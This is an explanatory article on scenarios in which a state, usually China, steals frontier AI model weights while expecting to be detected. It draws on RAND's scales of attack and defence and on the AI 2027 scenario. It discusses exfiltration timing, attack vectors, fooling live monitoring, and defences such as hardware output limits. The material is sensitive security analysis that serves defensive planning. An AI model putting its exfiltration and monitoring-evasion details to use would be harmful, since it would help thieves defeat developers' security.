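# Scenarios in which a state steals frontier AI weights knowing it will be detected

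## What it means to steal model weights and accept being detected

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They encode nearly all of the model's abilities, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the company that made it. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Leading American companies keep the weights of their frontier models secret, and security researchers and forecasters have asked whether a foreign state could steal them.

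Espionage normally depends on the victim not finding out. In several published scenarios, however, a state, usually China, steals the weights of a leading American model even though its planners expect the Americans to notice. Whether the theft makes sense for the state depends on how valuable the copy is and how much harm exposure would do.

### What a copy is worth

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, producing weights takes vast computing power and training data, plus algorithmic improvements that a company has accumulated over years. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training costs and pays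 only to run the model.

RAND noted that the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fill in. It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is far less information, and any of the many engineers who have to know it could carry it out in memory. A thief may also be able to infer the architecture from the stolen file. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the thief also needs some understanding of machine learning, and called all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights.

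Someone who wants only a few dangerous answers from a stolen model needs few chips. A state that wants the model to do research needs data centres full of them, to run many copies day and night. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the leading American company runs 200,000 copies of one of its models at once. A country short of chips could steal the same weights and get much less out of them.

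The developer loses control of the stolen copy. Companies monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Nevo said that neither safeguard works after a theft, because the thief runs the model on other machines and can retrain it to stop refusing. The company also cannot recall the file. By 2024, the weights of one leading model, and by RAND's count perhaps a second, had leaked and nobody could get them back.

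How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. Nevo argued that if the aim is to do something terrible with the model, it hardly matters that the company has a better one a few months later. It does matter in a contest between states, though Nevo thought a stolen model might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, considers the possible motives and finds several of them weak. A state such as Russia could not undercut the original company by selling access to the model, and the weights alone reveal little about how the company trained them. Banerjee saw more value in stealing an unreleased model that the company uses internally, provided it speeds up AI research. In theory, a country that stole a system giving a fivefold speed-up could accelerate its own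 research fivefold, though it would still need the chips to run it. Such a model loses value with every month of delay because the company is already using it.

### Detection, attribution and interruption

"Getting caught" covers four different events, which the scenarios often treat as one. The victim may detect the theft while data are still leaving, or only afterwards, when the thief already has a complete copy. Attribution means that the victim or its government concludes which state was responsible. Interruption means that the victim stops the theft before a usable copy has left.

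Intelligence writers have long distinguished hiding an act from hiding who did it. In an article for the national-security site Lawfare, the researcher Lennart Maschmeyer called an operation clandestine if it hides the activity itself and covert if it hides the sponsor. *AI 2027* uses the words more loosely, calling a theft "non-covert" if it involves no great effort to hide the activity. Writing about weight theft mostly uses "covert" in this everyday sense, to mean that the victim is not meant to notice the theft.

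The distinctions matter in a hypothetical case where a state wants to steal a two-terabyte file that will take 20 hours to copy out. Its planners assume that the company will discover the theft within a week and that Washington will name the state within a month, and they have decided to accept both.

If the company notices after 30 hours, the thieves already have their copy, and the public accusation and sanctions that follow do not take it back. If an alarm goes off in hour 5 and the company cuts the connection at the end of hour 6, the thieves have only 600 gigabytes, or 30% of the file. Part of a network's weights generally will not run at all, even as a weaker model, so the state faces the same accusation and sanctions without gaining a usable model. But the company can also detect the theft in progress and still lose its weights. This happens if the alarm goes off in hour 5 but managers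 spend most of a day arguing about whether it is real and whether to take a paid service offline, and act only at hour 22, when the thieves already have the whole file.

Write *T* for the time the copying takes, *D* for the time from the start until the victim notices, and *R* for the time the victim then needs to stop the transfer. The thieves get a complete copy if

*T* < *D* + *R*.

The inequality does not include attribution, and detection after the theft is the case in which *D* is larger than *T*. A thief who doesn't care about either can therefore still fail if the alarm comes early and the response is quick. The defender can try to change any of the three quantities. An upload limit, which caps how fast data can leave a data centre, lengthens *T*. If the company in the example had halved the permitted rate, the copying would have taken 40 hours, and even the managers who delayed until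 hour 22 would have acted in time.

In *AI 2027*, the company notices the transfer and the White House retaliates against China, but nobody interrupts the theft. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to that scenario, expects only that the American government would find out within a month. That could mean an alarm during the copying or a discovery weeks later, and the thief's chances of success would be very different in the two cases.

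### Why spies usually hide

The simplest reason for secrecy is to keep access. As Maschmeyer pointed out in Lawfare, a victim who discovers an operation can respond fairly simply, by arresting the spies, revoking the credentials they used, or repairing the flaw that let them in. Until then, the intruders can keep collecting information. Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds campaign, which analysts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders chose more than 200 organisations as high-value targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of undetected access. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief who stays hidden in an AI developer's systems can steal this year's model and come back for next year's.

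Secrecy also protects the tools. State services work hard to find flaws in widely used software because one flaw can serve many operations, but RAND observed that every use carries some risk of revealing it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of when to use such a resource, given that using it today may well prevent its use later. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains the model's two main properties in plain terms. Stealth is a resource's ability to stay undiscovered when used, and persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered when left unused. An owner whose tool has high persistence and low stealth should save it until the stakes are high. If persistence is low, the tool will soon be worthless anyway, so the owner loses little by using it now. The same reasoning applies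 to an agent on a company's staff, although the agent may also go to prison.

A state that is detected also risks retaliation. Subversion attracts states because it is cheaper and less risky than war, and Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* traces that advantage partly to secrecy. Banerjee thought it would harm a state diplomatically if the world knew that it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. A secret theft can also be discovered later through the thief's use of the model. Banerjee noted that the original developer could easily recognise its own work if a state published the weights or sold access to them. A state that wants lasting secrecy therefore has to hide the use as well as the theft, which is easier if the model runs only inside its own research laboratories.

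### What giving up secrecy buys

Staying hidden takes time. Maschmeyer (2021) argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* that the speed, intensity and control of cyber operations are negatively correlated, so an attacker who wants more of one must usually accept less of another. This is partly because of the work needed to stay undiscovered. The evidence is a case study of operations meant to weaken an enemy in the Russo-Ukrainian conflict, so it applies only partly to theft. A writer in War on the Rocks described a similar problem at US Cyber Command, which inherited from the intelligence community a culture of operations that last months and years.

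Dean defines how well a company protects its weights by whether it can stop a theft in under two months. The theft in *AI 2027* takes less than two hours. Two months is roughly 720 times as long, so a thief who finishes in two hours must move data about 720 times as fast on average, and will be correspondingly easier to notice. In exchange, the defender has only two hours to react, and the state gets the model while it is still new, which matters if the state wants it to speed up research.

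A state that accepts detection also gains the use of means that work only once, such as a flaw that the victim will repair the next day or an agent who will have to flee. These are of little use to a service that wants to keep coming back, but they work well for a single theft. The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* reason this way, believing that they can manage the theft "perhaps only once". Banerjee also thought that a thief might have just one chance before companies tightened their security, but added in a footnote that many chances would not be surprising, because security is hard.

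A state that accepts detection still gives up less secrecy than the phrase suggests. Maschmeyer argued in Lawfare that access must stay hidden at least until the operation produces its effect. In a theft of weights, that effect is a complete copy in the thief's hands, so the planners in the example could accept discovery in hour 30 but not in hour 5. All the preparation, which may take years, must stay as secret as in any other spying operation, and so must as much of the copying as possible.

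### RAND's scales of attack and defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the terms that *AI 2027* and much other work on the subject use for attackers and defences. Operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, rank attacking operations by their resources. Security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences by the strongest class of operation they should withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduced both scales in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the framework from weights to the know-how behind AI progress.

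| Attacking operation | People | Budget | Duration | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | up to $1,000 | several days | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | up to $10,000 | several weeks | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | up to $1 million | several months | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
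| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | up to $10 million | a year | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | up to $1 billion | years | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of OC5 |

The figures are rough upper bounds for each class. The budgets cover only the operation itself, and exclude the infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover, that OC4 and OC5 attackers already have. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful that they most want to succeed. RAND also describes the top level of defence, SL5, more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" attacks rather than one that "can likely thwart"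 them, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

RAND's OC scale doesn't account for how much an attacker minds being discovered. Two operations with the same staff and budget get the same rank even if one must go undetected for two months and the other needs only two undisturbed hours. Most of RAND's analysis of states also assumes that they try to avoid detection. A state that doesn't mind being discovered after the theft may therefore succeed with an OC4 operation where a state trying to stay hidden would need an OC5 operation.

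The sources on this kind of theft have different purposes. RAND's 2024 report is a security benchmark and does not forecast who will attack or when. *AI 2027* is a narrative scenario, a best guess made in April 2025 at how the next few years might go. Dean's *Security Forecast* supports it with estimates and anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. The sequel to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* are strategy papers written to persuade governments, and they weigh theft against sabotage. A successful theft in a scenario is evidence that informed people found the sequence of events believable, but it does not give a probability. The polls come closer to giving one, but they record the opinions of people who chose to attend a workshop on AI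 security.

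## RAND's 2024 report: secret theft as the normal case, open force as the extreme

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) adds a catalogue of ways to steal weights to RAND's scales of attack and defence, but it does not narrate a theft or describe how Washington would respond if it caught a state stealing a frontier model. China appears mostly in examples of past espionage, such as the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which a group based in China accessed tens of millions of security-clearance forms. Planning for the aftermath of a theft and action by governments were both outside the report's scope. Forecasters can therefore use RAND's scales to estimate what attackers can do, but have to work out for themselves what a state would risk.

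### How the experts scored attacks

RAND's 2024 report draws on existing literature and interviews with 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies before. Six were government national-security staff, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The report lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories, ranging from ordinary computer intrusion to supply chain attacks, human intelligence and unauthorised physical access. Most are listed because someone had already used them in a real attack. The report also includes some that experts thought new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

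The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some answered in words or ranges, so RAND described the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages.

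These percentages apply to a single operation against an average technology company with defences at only SL1, the weakest level. Success means that the vector directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A score of 5 for OC5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of stealing a model from a frontier developer.

RAND also pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If three operations each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. A thief who accepts detection can't rely on this calculation, because a company that notices a failed attempt will be on guard before the next one.

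### Why the scores cannot be adjusted for boldness

The experts did not estimate ability alone. Their scores cover the chance that the weakness exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is "willing to move forward with executing it" given the costs, the risk and the capacity required. In symbols,

*P* = *V* × *A* × *W*,

where *V* is the chance that the weakness exists, *A* the chance that the attacker can exploit it if it does, and *W* the chance that an attacker who can do so goes ahead.

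Nevo and colleagues published scores only for *P*. A *P* of 30%, which earns a score of 2, could mean that the attack is possible 30% of the time and the attacker would always go ahead, or that it is possible 90% of the time and the attacker would go ahead in a third of those cases. If a state decides it no longer minds exposure, so that *W* rises to 1, *P* stays at 30% in the first case but triples to 90% in the second, which would earn a 5. The published scores don't show which case applies, so anyone who raises a score to allow for a bolder attacker may be counting willingness twice.

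RAND assumed that foreign states steal weights in secret, and it listed this assumption among the reasons the scores may underestimate the threat. The exception it had in mind was a company's own government. Some intelligence services have a history of using state powers on their own soil, and RAND warned that companies in those countries would find their weights much harder to protect. It did not discuss a foreign state that steals quickly and accepts the consequences.

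According to the same list, many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The documented cases behind the catalogue are the ones that somebody discovered, and discovery alone doesn't show whether the attackers had cared about being detected.

### Armed break-in and military takeover

Two of the attack vectors, armed break-in and military takeover, may involve no secrecy. RAND wrote that an armed break-in "may (aim to) be a covert operation or not". It costs significantly more than simpler forms of physical access and is riskier for the organisation behind it, because its people could be arrested and a confrontation can escalate quickly. It is also easier to trace, since people with the necessary training and resources often have clearer links to whoever sent them. By contrast, RAND thought a capable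 state could anonymously hire criminals to get into an easily accessible site, at almost no risk to itself. The victim might detect that kind of intrusion without ever attributing it, but would be much more likely to identify who was behind an armed break-in.

The report's only example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a data facility in Chicago, where attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The case is evidence that some data centres have had poor physical security, but the attackers stole hardware and had no evident connection with espionage.

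In a military takeover, armed forces seize the whole facility. RAND considered this possible only for states and exceptionally large criminal organisations, but "not too difficult" for them, since they have people trained to attack much harder targets. The main obstacles are the enormous cost and the probable significant retaliation. RAND gave two precedents. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country, and a foreign military has attacked a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The first army was acting in its own country and the second was fighting a war, so neither case closely resembles a peacetime raid on an American company. RAND nevertheless thought that foreign militaries could start attacking frontier models if some models became strategically important for national security.

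The scores from Nevo and colleagues allow a comparison with less conspicuous vectors. An air-gapped network is one with no connection to the internet.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
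| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Military takeover is the only one of the 38 vectors with a 1 for OC4, and only one other vector has a score as low as 2 for OC5. Since RAND thought that an army could carry out the assault, the low scores probably reflect reluctance to accept the consequences, which means a small *W*. This is the strongest hint about willingness in the scores. A state already at war with the United States would have less further retaliation to fear, so a 2 might be too low for it.

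Armed break-in scores a 4 for OC5, or a 60–80% chance, which is surprisingly high given what RAND wrote about its risks. But direct physical access gets the same score, and 20 of the 38 vectors get a 5. A top-priority operation would therefore gain little by using force against the weakly defended company the experts had in mind. Force might look more attractive against a company that had blocked the quieter routes, but the scores don't cover that case.

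These numbers also warrant caution. The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion but disagreed widely about physical access and human intelligence, and they agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The interviewees were mostly specialists in information security and AI, but a score for military takeover depends heavily on how a government would weigh retaliation.

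### Which defences still work

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. Some of these measures block or slow copying even when the thief accepts detection. Others raise an alarm, which helps only if somebody responds in time, or deter people who fear exposure. RAND did not classify the measures this way, but its descriptions suggest the following division.

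| Measure | Level | Effect on a thief who accepts detection |
|---|---|---|
| Completely isolated network | SL5 | Still blocks most remote copying |
| Confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs | SL4 | Still keeps readable weights out of reach |
| Hardware-enforced limit on output rate | SL4 | Still slows the copying |
| Time-buffered review | SL4 | Works if a reviewer can refuse before the data leave |
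| Anomaly detection and alerts | SL4 | Works only if someone stops the transfer in time |
| Logging of all sensitive interactions | SL2 | Does little to stop the theft unless someone reads the logs at once; helps with attribution |
| Making employees aware that the company monitors access to weights | SL3 | May discourage an employee, but not the state |

The output limit changes the thief's options most. Copying the two-terabyte file in the example took 20 hours at 100 gigabytes an hour. At one gigabyte an hour, it would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. A state that was prepared for the company to notice on the second day would now have to stay hidden for nearly three months, so its willingness to be detected would help it very little. The limit has to be in the hardware, since intruders who control the software might be able to lift a software limit. RAND's general rule for SL4 is that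 defenders should no longer trust software-based assurances at critical points. Time-buffered review is weaker by the same reasoning, because RAND listed it as a software limitation.

At SL5, the rules on data transfer should stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND made an exception for models in production, because customers need to reach them, and called for more research on protecting them to the same standard. A company could more easily isolate an unreleased model. Isolation is also imperfect in practice. Many secret and top-secret networks run automatic tests for accidental connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication on such networks happened about 300 times a year.

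If isolation blocks remote attacks, a determined state may consider physical ones, and encryption might protect better against an open raid than against a secret visit. RAND warned that encryption alone does not stop intruders with physical access, because they can arrange to get the data later, when a legitimate user unlocks it. This approach depends on nobody noticing the visit. After an armed break-in, the company would presumably search the site and replace its keys before anyone resumed work. In a military takeover, however, the attackers control the building, and RAND noted that they could carry out much more complex operations inside it.

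Monitoring is much less useful against a thief in a hurry unless the company also responds quickly. Some of RAND's organisational measures could shorten *R*, the time the company needs to stop the transfer. SL4 calls for a security team with the authority to resist other interests in the company, and SL5 puts security well ahead of keeping services available. In the earlier example, rules like these could have prevented the day of argument that allowed the weights to be stolen.

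Even if a government is willing to face sanctions, an employee it tries to recruit inside the company may fear prison and refuse to help if they know about the monitoring. But RAND noted that recruiters can misrepresent who they are and what they want. An employee who doesn't know that a foreign state is involved may underestimate the danger.

### The dispute over rate limits and SL5

The experts RAND consulted had what the report called a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that have access to the weights. Some thought such limits were incredibly useful and would not greatly harm legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and could not be introduced without severely harming legitimate use.

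The disagreement may depend partly on how much data the system has to send out anyway. A thousand tokens of English text take up about 4.5 kilobytes, so a service that produces a billion tokens a day sends out about 4.5 gigabytes. If the company capped outgoing data at that level, a two-terabyte file would take more than 14 months to leave. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4.5 terabytes, and under a single cap at that level the same file could leave in less than 11 hours. The company could set a separate cap for each data centre, but it would then have to ensure that none had much spare capacity. A model used only by the company's own researchers may send out far less text, although they may also need to move large files for legitimate reasons.

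RAND agreed with the supporters enough to include hardware-enforced limits in SL4. In the report, Nevo and colleagues also listed physical limits on bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world among the advanced measures that companies should start on soon.

Experts disagreed more deeply about the highest levels of defence. At the extremes, some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company drastically cut the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

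In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national-security community. The critical measures against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and put in place, so they would be ready around 2029 if work had begun at once. On that timetable, a state planning a theft in 2026 or 2027 would not face SL5 defences. It could still face some individual SL4 measures, and a company that introduced output limits early would make a quick theft much harder even if the rest of its security lagged.

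### What the 2026 report on algorithmic insights changes

An AI developer's know-how is worth stealing, as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how algorithmic insights. Their report on it draws on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025, and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including the elicitation of insights, risks from former employees and shoulder surfing.

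The new vectors are included because people can pass on insights in words. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a casual conversation, and the experts named human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. Output limits don't prevent this, because there may be no large file to slow down. The copying time *T* can be a few minutes, and the employee who gives the insight away may not realise it was secret. A state that wants insights therefore has much less reason to accept detection than one that wants weights. It can collect insights quietly for years, and openly stealing weights could endanger this by prompting the company to tighten its security everywhere.

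Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed armed break-in and military takeover in their catalogue but gave each only a few lines. Their guide for coding the workshop notes described military takeover as a "low-probability, high-impact" scenario. Their account of attackers does not consider whether a state would mind being detected, and their scores don't make up for this omission. The experts judged feasibility yes or no, and the researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale, so a score may measure agreement among the experts more than the probability of success.

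The 2026 report helps explain when insights could replace stolen weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, so it may be worth more than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have made each new one much more useful.

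But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to train its own models before it can benefit from the insight, which may lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently. So a state that believes it has only a few months to catch up may still want the weights, which it can use at once, even if it can steal the insights in secret.

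## AI 2027: why China waits and then steals Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders plan a theft that they expect OpenBrain to notice, and they wait more than half a year for the right model to steal. OpenBrain is a fictional stand-in for whichever American company leads the field, and DeepCent is its fictional Chinese rival. The story was written one period at a time and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because from then on AI speeds up AI research so much that past trends are a poor guide. The theft takes place just past that point, in February 2027. *AI 2027* said the events of that year could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

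### How far behind China is in mid-2026

OpenBrain leads partly because its own models help with its research. AI 2027 measures this help with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI than without it. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which Agent-1 does not speed up, so overall progress is about 25% faster.

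DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. For comparison, AI 2027 cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out in January 2025 and competed with OpenAI's o1, released the month before. AI 2027 puts the true gap at more than a month, since OpenAI had probably had a similar model in-house for some time.

China also has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is twice what it had a year earlier and comes from Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips and some legal imports. The mixture is hard to work with. The 12% figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, although its count left out some chips.

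DeepCent is also falling behind on algorithms because its weaker models give less help with research. *AI 2027* estimates that a stolen copy of Agent-1 could immediately make Chinese research nearly 50% faster.

In AI 2027, China's leader, who has always preferred factories to software companies, commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026. The government starts merging the country's AI companies into a collective led by DeepCent and builds it a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in the Centralized Development Zone. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, while the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Even a theft that the Americans are sure to notice is less drastic than a blockade or an invasion.

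### Agent-1 now or a better model later

China's spies constantly collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. The weights are much harder to steal, because they fill several terabytes and sit on a well-protected server. OpenBrain has just reached SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not the agencies of a capable state. The Chinese hackers think they can succeed with help from spies inside the company. They also expect OpenBrain to discover the theft and tighten its security, so they may never get another chance.

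Chinese leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a more advanced model. If they wait, OpenBrain may improve its security until they can no longer get in. This is a reasonable fear, since the company was only at SL2 at the beginning of the year. But OpenBrain mostly blocks its security staff, about 5% of its employees, from doing anything that would slow research, and China's spies in the company could presumably see that.

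AI 2027 never shows how China's leaders decide when to steal the weights. They have not acted by the end of 2026, and then they order the theft of Agent-2. But the world the scenario describes suggests several reasons why waiting helped.

The most obvious reason to wait is that Agent-2 is better than Agent-1. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and Agent-2 can triple it. OpenBrain sells access to Agent-1 but keeps Agent-2 for its own use, so China cannot use Agent-2 by posing as a customer.

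China is also better prepared to use a stolen model and withstand retaliation. Its computing power has doubled since early 2026, so it can run more copies. The new zone holds 40% of that computing power by February 2027, up from nothing at the end of 2025, and DeepCent has cut the site off from outside networks. If China had stolen Agent-1 in mid-2026, nearly all of its chips would still have been where American hackers could reach them more easily.

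By waiting, China goes more than half a year without Agent-1's help and risks losing the chance to steal a model at all. In the story, the theft still succeeds, but it might have failed if China had waited a few more months. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February, and the President adds security requirements to the company's contract with the Defense Department. According to *AI 2027*, these changes "come too late" to prevent the theft.

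### The theft and the alarm

Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and about as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which are worth running. It is also only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. American officials are most interested in this hacking ability. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's technology industry advisers talk him out of it.

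Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. Several of them are spies, many coerced, for example through family in China. Chinese leaders therefore learn about the model almost as soon as Washington does, and they order their spies and hackers to steal it.

AI 2027 describes the operation as a series of small "smash and grab" thefts, meaning fast but "non-covert" ones. An insider helps, perhaps without knowing it. The thieves copy a file of roughly 3 terabytes and have all of it less than two hours after first breaking into the servers. The theft can be this short because data centres have very fast connections to the outside. The one in the story can send out around 100 gigabytes a second, so at full capacity the whole file would take about 30 seconds.

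"Non-covert" is a misleading description, however, because the thieves accept discovery only once they have the file. To avoid being interrupted before then, they disguise the transfers, fool the live monitoring or switch it off, and conceal where the data are going.

Despite the disguise, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer early one morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. This seems to conflict with AI 2027's assumption that the thieves have dealt with the live monitoring. Both can be true if the alarm came late, or from a system that the thieves had missed. AI 2027 doesn't specify how much of the file had been transferred before the alarm.

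Even an early alarm might not have saved the weights. If the AI had detected the transfer after half an hour, OpenBrain's leaders would have had at most 90 minutes, early in the morning, to understand the warning, decide that it was real and get somebody to cut the connection. OpenBrain could have let the monitor cut off suspicious transfers automatically, though this would have interrupted some legitimate work. The thieves would then have had to avoid detection by the monitor until they finished copying the weights.

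Washington also identifies the culprit surprisingly easily. The signs that a state was responsible are "unmistakable", but they would not show which state, and Russia is trying to steal the same model at the same time. AI 2027 doesn't explain how American officials rule Russia out. It may assume that China was the obvious suspect because it had the most to gain, or that American intelligence had other evidence. In reality, identifying the thief could take weeks, and the President might have to decide whether to retaliate while some doubt remained.

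### Why Russia fails

AI 2027 gives Russia's attempt only a few lines. It fails because the Russians "waited too long" and had not put enough effort into infiltrating the right places. China had also waited, but it had placed people inside OpenBrain years earlier, so it could use the delay to watch OpenBrain's models improve and choose one, while Russia still lacked access.

This makes the willingness to accept detection look less important than it first seems. Nothing in the story suggests that Russia minded getting caught more than China did, but Russia had no way to get to the weights. A government that stops caring about exposure during a crisis can't make up for having failed to recruit spies years before.

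Russia would also have gained less from a successful theft. Its spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AI project of its own to use them in. Even with finished weights, it would have lacked the chips to do much research.

AI 2027 doesn't mention whether OpenBrain noticed the Russian attempt. If OpenBrain had noticed it a few weeks before China's theft, it might have tightened its security in time. A state waiting for a better model therefore has to worry about other thieves as well as the victim's own plans. China's success also makes it harder for Russia to steal the weights, because the measures OpenBrain takes afterwards protect them against everyone.

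### How Washington retaliates

The White House puts OpenBrain under closer supervision and adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, whose first priority is to prevent another theft of weights. OpenBrain shuts most of its external connections. It keeps the links between its training data centres, which have to exchange weights quickly, but monitors these links more closely and adds another layer of encryption.

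The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because so much of China's computing power is now in the isolated zone. Dean estimates that American sabotage reduces DeepCent's research multiplier by 2% in December 2026 and by only 3% in April 2027, two months after the theft.

Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious, but no fighting follows. The story contains no public accusation against China and no sanctions for the theft. The United States tightens chip export restrictions in August, but only because officials have become alarmed about the race as a whole.

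So China suffers little in the first few months, and this assumption is one of the main reasons the theft looks sensible. It has some basis, since American leaders have few ways of hurting DeepCent without starting a war, and the United States had already restricted chip exports before the theft. But a real president might impose broad trade sanctions, which the story leaves out, or strike the new zone's power supply. Chinese leaders could not know in advance that the response would be so mild.

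Dean estimated that the sabotage would slow DeepCent by 10% in August 2027 and by 40% in December, as OpenBrain's models became much better at hacking. By August, American officials have asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres with conventional weapons, as a last resort if the American lead is in danger. The theft is not the only cause, since the two countries would have competed anyway. However, Dean expected the cyberattacks to become more aggressive especially after the theft, so it may hurt China more in December than in February.

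### What DeepCent gains

DeepCent cannot use Agent-2 at full strength immediately. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more chips, which are worse on average and of several kinds. Some of them cannot run the standard Nvidia software, which makes the code slower and more likely to fail. Solving these problems takes a lot of engineering and testing, and Agent-2 is good at both. Within about a month, with the stolen model's help, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

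OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027, so Agent-2 is the best model in the world for only about a month after the theft. Even during that month, China's copy falls out of date, because it is a single day's version and OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously, updating its weights every day.

Dean estimated the multipliers of both companies before and after the theft. The figures for December 2027 assume that neither side slows down.

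| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Between December and April, DeepCent's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4. Without the theft, a six-month lag would have given it roughly the multiplier OpenBrain had in October 2026, which was less than 2. By this rough comparison, the stolen model at least doubles the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic research that spring.

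The advantage doesn't last. By August, DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further but is moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. AI 2027 describes the gap between the two countries' models as now more likely to grow than to shrink.

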